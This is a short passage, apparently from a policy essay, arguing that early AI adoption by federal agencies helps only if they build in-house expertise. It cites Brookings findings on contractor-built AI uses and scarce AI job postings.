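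Starting early reduces the danger only if an agency uses the extra time to learn. Brookings found that contractors had helped develop 72% of the deployed federal AI uses whose origin was known. It also found only 160 advertisements since the start of 2025 for full-time federal jobs that explicitly required AI expertise. An agency that gives every employee a chatbot early but hires nobody who can test one will be almost as unprepared for an emergency as an agency that waited.
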